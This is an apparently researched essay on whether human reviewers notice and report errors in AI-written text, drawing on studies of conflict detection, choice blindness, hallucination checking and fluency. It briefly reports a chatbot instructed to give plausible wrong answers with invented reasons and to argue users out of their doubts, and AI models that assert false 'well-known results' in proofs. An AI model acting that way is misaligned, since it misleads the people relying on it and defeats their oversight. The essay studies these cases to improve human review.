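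When the description and the numbers conflicted, the 247 students answered only 20 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 95 percent of the control problems. But they were also about 10 points less confident in their answers to the conflicting problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. The drop was the same size when De Neys and colleagues counted only wrong answers. It also appeared on the first problem each student saw, so the students had not simply learned to look for a trick. Confidence again dropped by about 10 points in a second experiment with 147 students and a different problem, although the result for the first problem alone narrowly missed significance. Among adolescents, the drop was about 10 points at age 16 but only 4 at age 13.

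In an earlier study, people who solved such problems aloud and chose the tempting answer hardly ever mentioned the numbers. If what they felt was doubt, they gave no reason for it, which makes it a gut error signal in the full sense. De Neys and colleagues conclude that people implicitly grasp the rules they break and go wrong because they fail to resist the tempting answer.

They also mention that people may instead consider the numbers, find them less persuasive than the description, and answer accordingly. Anyone weighing mixed evidence should be less confident than someone whose evidence all agrees, whether or not they reach the right answer. The drop in confidence would then reflect the difficulty of the problem, not a sense of having made a mistake.

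Even on the hopeful interpretation, a reviewer would find this signal hard to use. The published statistics imply that the average drop in confidence was about half the standard deviation of the drops, so if they followed a bell curve, about three students in ten showed no drop. The researchers could see the drop only because they had a control version of each problem. A reviewer who feels 75 percent sure of an argument cannot know that a sound version would have left them 85 percent sure.

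### Doubt in the wrong place

De Neys and colleagues' conclusion fits a broader theory that people have logical intuitions, an automatic sense of whether something follows. In other experiments that seemed to support the theory, people rated statements as more likable, and even as brighter on the screen, when they followed logically. But these effects vanished or shrank when later experimenters controlled for superficial features, such as words the conclusion repeated from the premises.

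Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, tested the theory on bad arguments. They begin with this one:

*All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.*

People often accept the argument that roses must be flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The same reasoning would prove that humans are flowers, since humans need water too. Error C has the same flaw, with well-enforced bus lanes in place of flowers and the Harbour Road lane in place of roses.

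If people have logical intuitions, the roses argument should trouble them, because they believe its conclusion even though it doesn't follow from the premises. The humans argument should not trouble them, because its conclusion doesn't follow and they don't believe it either. In their first experiment, Kosourikhina and Handley gave students 64 arguments and analysed the answers of 94 students. Half the arguments were valid, and half of both the valid and the invalid ones had believable conclusions. After each argument, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

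The students' confidence depended more on whether the conclusion was believable than on whether the argument was valid. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, they judged it correctly only 28 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 72. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they were right 51 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 66. So they were more confident on the invalid arguments that they got wrong more often. With valid arguments, too, they were less confident when the conclusion was unbelievable (69 against 76).

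A further comparison gives stronger evidence against relying on unease. Students who rejected a believable conclusion were about 13 points less confident than those who accepted one, whether or not the argument was valid. Rejecting the conclusion is correct when the argument is invalid, so in those cases the students who were right felt more doubt than those who were wrong. If the students who were right had taken their doubt as a sign of error, they would have switched to the wrong answer.

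To test the students' intuitions, Kosourikhina and Handley gave them arguments made of nonsense words and seven seconds to judge each one. The students accepted 73 percent of the valid arguments and 66 percent of the invalid ones, which was not a significant difference. In the second experiment, the figures were 63 and 62 percent. So when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, most people had no intuition that could conflict with their belief. They may accept arguments whose conclusions repeat the terms of the premises, or treat a likely conclusion as a proven one.

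The first experiment is the better of the two. In the second, one printed example of an "invalid" argument is that all whales are mammals and mammals can walk, so whales can walk. If the second premise means all mammals, the argument is valid, and people were right to hesitate over it. The first experiment has a smaller problem, which is that many of its unbelievable conclusions followed odd premises, such as that any animal that meows is a dog. These premises may have lowered confidence by themselves, but the doubt would still have come from strange content rather than bad logic.

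The two sets of results are compatible if, as Kosourikhina and Handley argue, people lose confidence when any two intuitions disagree, whether or not either is logical. A group of 995 women and 5 men immediately suggests "woman", which can compete with the description of Jo. Nothing about the roses argument suggests "no", so a wrong answer may raise no doubt when no other intuition competes with it.

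For Error C, the most promising competitor is a counterexample. People are more likely to reject this kind of argument when they can easily think of one, and a planner who remembers the roadworks on Harbour Road already has one. Local knowledge may therefore help more here than a course in logic. The briefing's argument still has some value, because falling delays do make good enforcement a little more likely, but the briefing is wrong to say "must".

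### How well mathematicians agree about faulty logic

Professional mathematicians judge arguments for a living, unlike the students in psychology experiments, who have no training in it. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded proofs that AI models had written for research-level problems. The grader was normally the person who had set the problem, who also had a sample solution. Graders gave each proof a score from 0 to 3 and recorded whether it contained faulty logic, invented results, wrong calculations or conceptual misunderstandings.

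Several mathematicians independently graded the same answers to 18 of the questions, which allowed 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. The pairs agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7 percent of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If graders err independently and are equally likely to err in either direction, two graders who are each right about 79 percent of the time would be expected to agree 66.7 percent of the time.

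That doesn't mean a fifth of faulty proofs would get past an expert, because two graders may have classified the same error differently, one as a conceptual misunderstanding and the other as faulty logic. Graders' overall scores were within one point of each other in 89.6 percent of comparisons, but matched exactly in only 56.2 percent. The additional graders also knew less about the problems than the people who had set them. Some marked a solution wrong because they doubted a result it cited, which was real but unfamiliar to them.

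On the other hand, these mathematicians studied the proofs carefully rather than reporting a first impression. The errors were also hard to spot. Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed proof often contained just one false claim or unjustified assumption, which made the rest of the problem much easier. The models stated it confidently, sometimes as a "well-known result". A reader who has never heard of the result is in the same position as the planner with Error B, however skilled they are in logic. Asking a second model may not help, because different models sometimes took the same shortcut.

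### A direct test with AI errors

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested most directly whether readers register AI errors that they fail to report. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 27 people while they checked photograph descriptions written by a small AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For each of 60 photographs, the researchers took one sentence with an error and one without from the model's description. They used GPT-4 to check that no sentence was obviously false without the photograph.

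Participants looked at a photograph for six seconds. They then read a sentence one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds a word, and said whether it matched the photograph. On average, each person judged 101 of 120 sentences correctly, or 84 percent. They caught about 91 percent of errors about how things in the photograph were related, 89 percent of errors about which things were there, and 86 percent of errors about details such as number or state.

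The researchers then compared the brain's responses to errors the participant caught, errors the participant missed, and accurate words in sentences the participant accepted. They made each comparison in seven scalp regions and four periods, from 50 to 750 milliseconds after the word appeared. Caught errors produced larger responses than accurate words in all four periods. Missed errors did not differ significantly from accurate words in any of the 28 comparisons.

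Zhu and colleagues also trained computer classifiers to use the recordings to distinguish errors from accurate words. They scored the classifiers by the chance that a randomly chosen error would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen accurate word, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For caught errors, the scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 for single words and reached 0.98 for whole sentences. For missed errors, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.57. Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed errors do not set off the brain's usual process of checking facts. If so, a reviewer who misses an error has no hidden signal that they could learn to notice.

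The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers, mainly because the participants missed so few errors. The catch rates imply that each person caught about 53 of the 60 errors and missed only about seven. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so the average response to missed errors was nearly three times as noisy as the average response to caught ones. Two participants made only eight wrong judgements of any kind.

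With so few missed errors, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, and they infer that no medium or large difference exists. But that leaves a 20 percent chance of missing a difference of that size, and a higher chance of missing a smaller one. The 0.46 figure is also optimistic, since the standard formula gives about 0.56 for 27 people and an ordinary two-sided test. The largest of the 28 differences between missed errors and accurate words was about 0.37, too small for the study to detect reliably.

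The classifiers' failure doesn't settle the matter either. If caught errors look different from accurate words, and missed errors look just like accurate words, a classifier should easily tell caught errors from missed ones. But the scores for that comparison were also close to guessing, from 0.46 to 0.55. Most of the classifiers labelled almost none of the missed errors as errors when comparing them with accurate words, and labelled nearly everything as caught when comparing them with caught errors. They had too few missed errors to learn from, and when one category is that rare, a classifier can do well by ignoring it.

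Another difficulty is that the researchers sorted the words by the answers participants gave afterwards. Someone may have missed an error because they never noticed how many birds were in the photograph, so their brain had nothing to compare the sentence with, as with Error B. Or their attention may have wandered. The responses to caught and missed errors already differed between 50 and 120 milliseconds after the word appeared, which is very early to have understood the word, let alone compared it with a picture. That difference may show only that people catch more errors when they are alert.

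Sorting by participants' answers also makes the result for caught errors less informative. Participants can decide on their answer once a word contradicts the photograph, but not from an accurate word alone. Zhu and colleagues note that other studies have found larger responses to words that matter to the reader's task. The later part of the response may therefore reflect a decision the person has just made rather than an earlier warning. A headset that can recognise only the errors its wearer has already caught would be of little use to a reviewer.

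In one passage, Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite about missed errors, that readers "still subconsciously register semantic conflict". Their evidence is the brain's response between 280 and 550 milliseconds, which includes the N400, a dip in voltage that grows when a word fits its context badly. Caught and missed errors did not differ significantly in that period, so the brain may have registered both. But the difference only just missed significance (p = 0.057 in five of the seven regions, after correction for multiple tests). If the brain had registered the missed errors, the response to them should also have differed from the response to accurate words, and it did not. Over the centre of the scalp, where caught errors stood out most clearly in that period, the comparison between missed errors and accurate words gave an uncorrected p of 0.56.

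So the experiment doesn't show whether readers register the errors they miss. The Chinese-character experiment did find a distinct response to missed alterations, but that response was hard to interpret. A better test would need errors that are harder to spot, so that people missed more of them, and confidence ratings to separate the half-noticed errors from the rest.

It would also need to look at false alarms. If participants made 19 wrong judgements on average and missed seven errors, they must have rejected about 12 of the 60 accurate sentences, or around 20 percent, even though they had seen the evidence seconds earlier. Zhu and colleagues left these rejected sentences out of their comparisons. In these cases the reader presumably misremembered the photograph, so a true sentence conflicted with a false memory. If the brain's response depends on conflict with what the reader believes,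 these sentences should have produced the same response as the errors that readers caught.

### When a clash indicates an error

Most of the behavioural evidence supports that prediction. People are slower to say "yes" after opinions they reject, they are more likely to reject true claims they dislike, and they doubt arguments with unbelievable conclusions whether or not the logic is sound. Readers feel uneasy when a text conflicts with the beliefs active in their minds as they read, so their unease indicates a false claim only when those beliefs are right.

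A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that every claim in a draft is either true or false, that the reader has an active belief about a share *k* of them, and that a share *a* of those beliefs are right. The reader feels uneasy whenever a claim contradicts an active belief, and at no other time. Then:

hit rate = *k* × *a*

false-alarm rate = *k* × (1 − *a*)

If the planner has active beliefs about 80 percent of the claims about the city's own bus lanes, and 95 percent of those beliefs are right, the planner's unease will pick out 76 percent of the false claims and 4 percent of the true ones. If one claim in ten is false, about two-thirds of the planner's doubts will be justified. For schemes abroad, if the planner has active beliefs about only 30 percent of the claims, and 60 percent of those beliefs are right, unease will pick out 18 percent of the false claims and 12 percent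 of the true ones. With one claim in ten false again, only about one doubt in seven will be justified.

These figures are invented, and real unease comes in degrees. But the formulas don't include the strength of the reader's convictions. If half the active beliefs are right, true and false claims cause unease equally often and d′ is zero, however strong the feeling. If fewer than half are right, as may happen with popular misconceptions, true claims will cause unease more often than false ones.

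## Noticing that something is wrong and not saying so

An uneasy reviewer still has to decide that the text is to blame and then tell someone, which are the fourth and fifth steps in the chain. Failures at these steps are hard to detect from outside, because a reviewer who noticed nothing behaves just like one who noticed and kept quiet. Psychologists who study choice blindness have the same problem. Their early experiments seemed to show that people overlook glaring changes to their own decisions, but later ones suggest that many participants saw the changes and said nothing.

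### Reasons for choices that people never made

In 2005 Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants let 87 percent of these swaps pass without comment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, while others mentioned features that the photograph in their hand did not have.

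Choice blindness is the failure to report that someone has secretly swapped one's choice for another option, often while giving reasons for choosing that option. Despite the name, the experiment did not establish that people who didn't report the swap had failed to notice it.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions because people may not care much which stranger's face they prefer. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off and exposed a version that supported surveillance. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed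 with a ban now seemed to strongly agree with the monitoring.

Each participant had to explain two reversed answers. Participants corrected about 41 percent of the reversals at once. The figure rises to 47 percent when it includes reversals where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. Based on their judgments, 53 percent of the participants argued unequivocally against their own stated view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement caught more reversals, but nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings still went undetected.

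Hall and colleagues doubted that people were hiding what they had noticed. They had made it easy to correct an answer, since anyone can misread a form, and the participants who accepted reversals seemed truly surprised to learn of the trick. If people had moral gut feelings, they argued, the reversals "ought to have felt wrong". But the surprise is weak evidence that these participants had noticed nothing, because even those who corrected their answers hardly ever suspected a trick. They thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Someone who thought the same but said nothing would have been just as surprised.

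### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to a task closer to reviewing. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the worker's choice, and asked for written reasons. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one the worker had rejected.

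The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. One worker had chosen an answer that explained how people came to link the planet Venus with Lucifer. The page instead displayed the answer the worker had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu used AI models, with manual checks, to sort the workers' reasons by which answer they fitted. In 21 percent of the swaps, the reasons fitted the displayed answer, as in the Lucifer case. In 35.5 percent, they were too vague to fit either one ("Good response. I like it"). In 34.5 percent, which Wu calls "recall", they fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen. One worker praised extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the chosen answer.

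Wu interprets the recall cases as implicit detection of the swap. A simpler explanation is that the workers did not reread the page. Someone who has just compared two answers can say from memory why they preferred one of them, without noticing any mismatch.

The questionnaire at the end gives better evidence that some workers noticed something and didn't say so. Nine workers who hadn't objected to any of their four swaps described the manipulation in their answers. They may have noticed it earlier and kept quiet, or worked it out only when they thought back while answering.

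The 9 percent figure also depends on a strict definition. A worker counted only if they said that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked. Criticising the displayed answer did not count, although an organisation would want that criticism in an ordinary review.

Developers use raters' choices between answers to train reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Wu found that reversing between a sixth and a third of the choices halved the average gap in score between better and worse answers, while the usual accuracy measure fell only slightly. A rater who notices a wrong choice and says nothing does the same damage as one who never notices. But the choices in the experiment were reversed deliberately, so it does not show how many real training labels are wrong.

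### What the silent participants had noticed

Noticing that something is wrong and not saying so is called covert detection. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to look for it. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought others had rated more beautiful. They later saw a photograph on the computer for five seconds and had to explain their choice, but eight times the photograph was the wrong one. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the researchers explained the swaps, handed out a sheet with all 30 pairs, and asked participants to mark the swapped ones.

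Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time but identified 84 percent on the sheet. They marked only about 3 percent of the pairs without a swap, so they were not just marking pairs freely. Their average d′ was about 2.7, which means they distinguished swapped from unswapped pairs very well. The ten people who had not objected to any swap still marked nearly seven pairs on average, about as many as everyone else. The gap was widest for the first swap, which 10 of the 41 participants objected to and 31 later identified.

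In the questionnaire, 13 people who had objected to some swaps but not others gave reasons for keeping quiet. Eleven of them thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven suspected a fault in the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, nine assumed that the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Others seem not to have cared much. One participant, who later identified the swap correctly, explained that the pictures were very similar and that it had been "a 50:50 decision".

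These reasons correspond to different failures in the chain. A participant who blames a slip of the finger has noticed the mismatch but attributed it to the wrong cause, which is a failure at the fourth step. One who thinks the mismatch is intended sees nothing to report. The planner could easily do either with Error A. On reading that the first bus lane opened in 2021, the planner might wonder whether the 2017 opening was only a trial, or assume that the council now counts from a later date.

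Eight of the ten people who never objected also said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped photograph. One participant said "Huh? I did not choose that" when the first wrong photograph appeared, and then explained why they had chosen it. This weakens what had looked like the best evidence of blindness in the older studies, because people can give plausible reasons for a choice they know they never made.

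Some participants who kept quiet about the swaps seem to have noticed them before they saw the sheet. Before explaining anything, Grassi and colleagues asked whether participants had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps, including some who had not objected to any. Participants' pupils also widened at the moment of the swap when they objected, and nearly as much when they kept quiet but later identified it. Grassi and colleagues accept that inference may have inflated the reports people gave after seeing the sheet, since they might have remembered which photograph they liked and which one they had to explain, and worked out the swap from that.

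### Swaps that people never mentioned

The first experiment does not show that participants' eyes responded to swaps they had not consciously noticed, because participants could later identify most of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Only the 23 swaps that participants mentioned neither at the time nor afterwards are relevant, and the researchers had usable recordings for 16 of them, from 11 people.

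Pupils were 0.25 units wider on these trials than on trials without a swap, on a standardised scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.61). The interval includes zero, so there may have been no reaction, but it also includes 0.53, the average widening on swaps that people identified only later. The experiment is good evidence that people notice things without saying so, but it provides almost no evidence for or against detection without awareness.

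In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in many earlier choice blindness studies. They objected to 60 percent of the 184 swaps at the time but identified only 43 percent afterwards. They never mentioned 48 of the swaps, about a quarter. This time their pupils did widen on these swaps, by 0.53 units (p = 0.01).

Some of this apparent pre-conscious detection may be forgetting, because the memory test was much less reliable with these faces. Participants failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had objected to out loud, so they presumably also forgot some they had noticed silently. They identified 20 silent swaps. If they remembered silent swaps as often as reported ones, about 53 percent of the time, they must have noticed about 38 in all. They would then have noticed and forgotten about 18 of the 48 swaps they never mentioned.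 This estimate is rough, since some of the 20 were probably lucky guesses. It also leaves 30 swaps unexplained, so it does not rule out detection without awareness. Asking people to bet on each answer, as in the key-press experiment, might have distinguished swaps they forgot from swaps they detected without awareness, but it would also have made them more watchful.

Grassi and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the unreported swaps in the two experiments were covert detections. That estimate is probably too high for a card trick, where the participant is holding the false photograph and objecting comes close to accusing the experimenter. They acknowledge that people's reasons for silence may differ in that setting, but see no reason why covert detection should disappear.

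### Doubts that come out when someone asks

Other experiments suggest that people who notice an error and say nothing will sometimes report it when asked. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version of the face experiment with 32 people in Singapore. Participants objected to 17 percent of the swaps at the time, and 12 of them objected at least once. When asked in a questionnaire whether they had noticed any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps. After reading that some participants had seen swapped faces, 26 of the 32 said they were in that group, though some may have guessed. The more useful finding is that the second group of 12 described the swaps before the questionnaire mentioned them.

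People who objected once did not do so reliably. Of the 12 who objected to a swap, seven failed to object to a later one.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, studied eyewitness identification, where silence could send the wrong person to prison. Their 119 participants watched films of four minor crimes and tried to pick the perpetrators out of photo line-ups. Two days later, they had to justify their four decisions as if to a judge, but the researchers had swapped two of them. Participants objected to 19 percent of the swaps at once. They reported another 5.5 percent when asked if anything had seemed strange, and another 37 percent when told that some participants had seen swapped faces. The last figure is a generous estimate of detection, since a person who picked one of the four cases at random had an even chance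 of being right.

Participants who read a warning beforehand that procedural errors can occur tended to object sooner than those warned afterwards, but they did not detect more swaps overall. This suggests that a general warning mostly prompts objections that people would have raised anyway when asked later.

Participants also rated their confidence in each decision before and after the swap. Average confidence fell from 69 to 44 percent on swapped cases and from 71 to 66 percent on the others. The people who objected can't account for the whole drop on swapped cases. Even if their confidence fell to zero, the average for the 81 percent of swaps that drew no objection would be about 54, and it would be lower if the objectors kept any confidence. So if both groups started out equally confident, silent participants lost at least 15 points, three times the drop on unswapped cases. This loss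 is a kind of gut error signal, but people seem to have taken it as doubt about their own memory.

Asking people about their answers worked less well in the largest study of this kind. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Nearly 2,500 people completed the version with swaps, in which the software moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. The researchers then asked them how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it. Participants left 55 percent of the moved answers unchanged. They were less confident in the moved answers, even those they left unchanged, which the researchers call unconscious detection.

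That name goes beyond the evidence. A person can notice a wrong answer and not bother to change it. The software also always moved answers to just past the middle of the scale, and people may feel less sure of any lukewarm opinion, including their own. Still, people were asked about every swap, and more than half of the swaps went uncorrected. Perhaps "would you like to change your answer?" is a poor question, because it is about what people want to do now, not whether they gave that answer.

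### What a swapped choice has to do with a wrong fact

Choice blindness experiments test whether people remember their own choice and say so when it changes, so none of these figures is a miss rate for factual errors. A rater in Wu's experiment could spot every false statement in a displayed answer and still count as blind to the swap. The planner reading the briefing hasn't chosen anything, and has to know when the bus lane opened to catch Error A.

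The experiments would apply more directly if the planner approved one version of the briefing and the AI system then revised it. The planner would rely on memory to notice any changes, and could probably defend the new version if asked.

These findings also affect how an organisation should interpret a reviewer's response. The planner may have had doubts about the briefing even if they returned it without comment. A fluent paragraph from the planner on why the briefing is sound is little evidence of a careful check, because participants wrote such paragraphs about answers they had just rejected.

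### Hesitating and then accepting

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied false information instead of swapped choices. They had 77 people do three tasks with a chatbot instructed to give plausible wrong answers. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking with invented reasons to support it, for example that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited.

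The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and used software to group similar stretches of activity. One pattern appeared only among people whose rankings the chatbot had heavily influenced. They paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. Their messages included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant recalled arguing with the chatbot, "and it convinced me."

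Unlike the silent participants in the choice blindness experiments, these people voiced their doubt. They had the relevant knowledge and doubted the right thing, but they took the doubt to the chatbot that had made the error, which the researchers had told to stand by its answer. Liu and colleagues call this monitoring without control, meaning that people sensed a problem but did not check it elsewhere.

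The evidence for this pattern is thin. It comes from nine people in the ranking task only, and the researchers inferred hesitation from pauses and typing without measuring doubt directly. A long pause may just mean that someone is reading. The pattern includes going back to the chatbot, so it leaves out anyone who hesitated and then used a search engine. The study therefore cannot show how often hesitation ends in acceptance. Participants had only 15 minutes and were told to use the chatbot, which discouraged checking elsewhere.

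### Silence and the absence of a signal

An unreported error looks the same in the results whether the reviewer had silent doubts about the answer or none. Most research on AI advice cannot separate the two cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such studies and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. It finds that nearly all the studies measure reliance and few measure doubt.

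The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The model in the previous section assumed that reviewers mention every unease they feel. If they keep some of it back, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fall in the same proportion. With that section's invented figures for the city's own bus lanes, a planner who mentions only half of their doubts flags 38 percent of the false claims instead of 76, and 2 percent of the true ones instead of 4. An organisation can recover much of the difference by asking directly whether anything seemed wrong and by making it easy to flag a passage without giving a reason. This will also bring back the false alarms, and perhaps add some if the question leads people to report weaker doubts. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute. Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence for such warnings as weak and mixed, and cite a trial in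 which one made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

Asking the planner whether anything on the page seemed wrong would help much less with the schemes abroad, because most of the false claims about them never cause the planner any doubt. The planner might well mention the wrong date, but would not mention the 14 percent.

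## How fluent wording and a confident tone change the sense of error

The planner's briefing reads smoothly throughout, even in the sentences that are wrong. People judge a claim partly by what psychologists call fluency, or how easy it is to take in. A statement that is easy to read, or merely familiar, tends to seem truer.

Fluency could harm a review in two ways. It could weaken the signal, which lowers the reviewer's sensitivity (d′). Or it could leave the signal alone and raise the criterion, so that the reviewer flags only stronger doubts. In the second case the reviewer still has useful doubts, and a question might bring them out. (If fluency makes every statement feel slightly truer, the effect on hits and false alarms is the same as raising the criterion, so the two can be treated as one.)

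### How ease of reading becomes a feeling of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in coloured letters on a white background. Blue and red letters were easier to read than green, yellow and light blue ones. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones true about as often as chance. The colour of the letters was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so the students had apparently mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth.

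The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations according to *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015). People also rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This effect is larger, about 0.49 standard deviations in an older meta-analysis of 70 studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. A briefing that repeats the 14 percent figure in its summary, second section and conclusion may make the figure more believable without adding any evidence.

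Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew they were false. Psychologists had long assumed that this happened only with claims people couldn't check against their own knowledge. The paper proposed that people judge a statement by its fluency first and consult their memory only if it doesn't already feel right. If so, the planner could accept the sentence about 2021 in Error A before remembering the opening in 2017.

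*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes the view that people rely on fluency before knowledge when they judge whether a statement is true. On seven existing datasets, a refined knowledge-first model did about as well as a refined fluency-first model. A further experiment with 198 people included absurd statements as well as plausible ones. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd statements. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

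In their second experiment, 126 students read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one before each statement. The helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, but this time both fitted poorly. If the planner's memory of 2017 came to mind, it would probably outweigh fluency but not remove its influence entirely. With Error B, there is no such memory to counteract fluency.

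In both experiments, repetition raised belief in true statements at least as much as in false ones. So it made people more willing to say "true", which amounts to a higher threshold for flagging errors, without making them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

These experiments differ from reviewing. They varied fluency through colour contrast and repetition, which are convenient in a laboratory but don't change how well a sentence is written. Good prose plausibly has a similar effect, but the experiments don't establish how large it would be.

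### Whether awkward text makes people think harder

If readers are less careful with easy text, making it harder to read might help. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Among students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90 percent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in small grey print. The result suggested that something as easy as changing the font could make readers more careful.

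In 2015, however, Meyer and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on the number of correct answers. The fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that people thought any better. Making a briefing harder to read is therefore unlikely to help the planner find Error C.

### When polish stops being a clue

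Trusting fluent text can be reasonable. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argued that people do it because they have learned that fluent statements are more often true. True claims tend to fit with what people already know and to come up repeatedly, and both make them easier to process. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, after a learning phase in which the fluent statements were mostly false, participants judged fluent statements to be false more often, reversing the usual effect.

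Good writing was a reasonable clue for a similar reason. Someone who took care over the prose had often taken care over the facts, and someone who didn't understand the subject often wrote about it badly. Suppose that 90 of every 100 documents a reader receives are right, and that human authors polish 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The reader then receives:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
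|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 72 | 3 | 96% |
| Rough | 18 | 7 | 72% |

Seeing that a document is polished should raise the reader's confidence that it is right from 90 to 96 percent. Suppose instead that an AI system writes all 100 documents, gets 90 right as before, and polishes the right and wrong ones equally. A polished document is now 90 percent likely to be right, the same as before the reader saw the prose. A reader who keeps the old habit will be 96 percent sure of each one and will expect four errors in every 100 polished documents when there are ten.

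Losing roughness as a cue to error hurts the reader more than overconfidence does. With the human documents, a reader who checked only the 25 rough ones would find seven of the ten that were wrong. That is a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. With the AI system's documents, roughness has a d′ of zero, so an equally perceptive reader who checked any 25 of them would find two or three errors on average.

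Unkelbach's result suggests that readers could unlearn the habit of treating fluency as a sign of truth. To do so, they would need to find out which fluent statements were false, but reviewers seldom hear about the errors they missed. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* also reports that people find it harder to learn that fluency signals falsehood when the fluency comes from repetition than when it comes from colour contrast. Even a reader who learned to distrust polished text would be no better at picking out the ten bad documents.

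### Length, explanations and tone in AI answers

Experiments with language models come closer to a reviewer's situation. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely answers from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra length did not improve accuracy.

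Steyvers and colleagues also had the models vary the tone of their explanations to match the probability each model assigned to its answer. People then judged the models' accuracy more realistically and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a confident tone does damage mainly when it is the same for every answer. A tone that varies with the chance of being right helps readers spot errors, much as rough prose used to, but only when the model assigned the wrong answer a lower probability.

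In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues tested the effects of several features of AI answers separately. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong, which again looks like a change of criterion. But people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or a self-contradictory explanation. These two features helped people pick out errors rather than just making them warier of everything. Self-contradictions help reviewers because they are visible on the page, but a model that writes more coherently will leave fewer of them.

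Some trust in AI output is unrelated to its wording. In an earlier experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. An experiment that compares AI text with human text therefore has to hide which is which before researchers can attribute a difference in trust to the wording.

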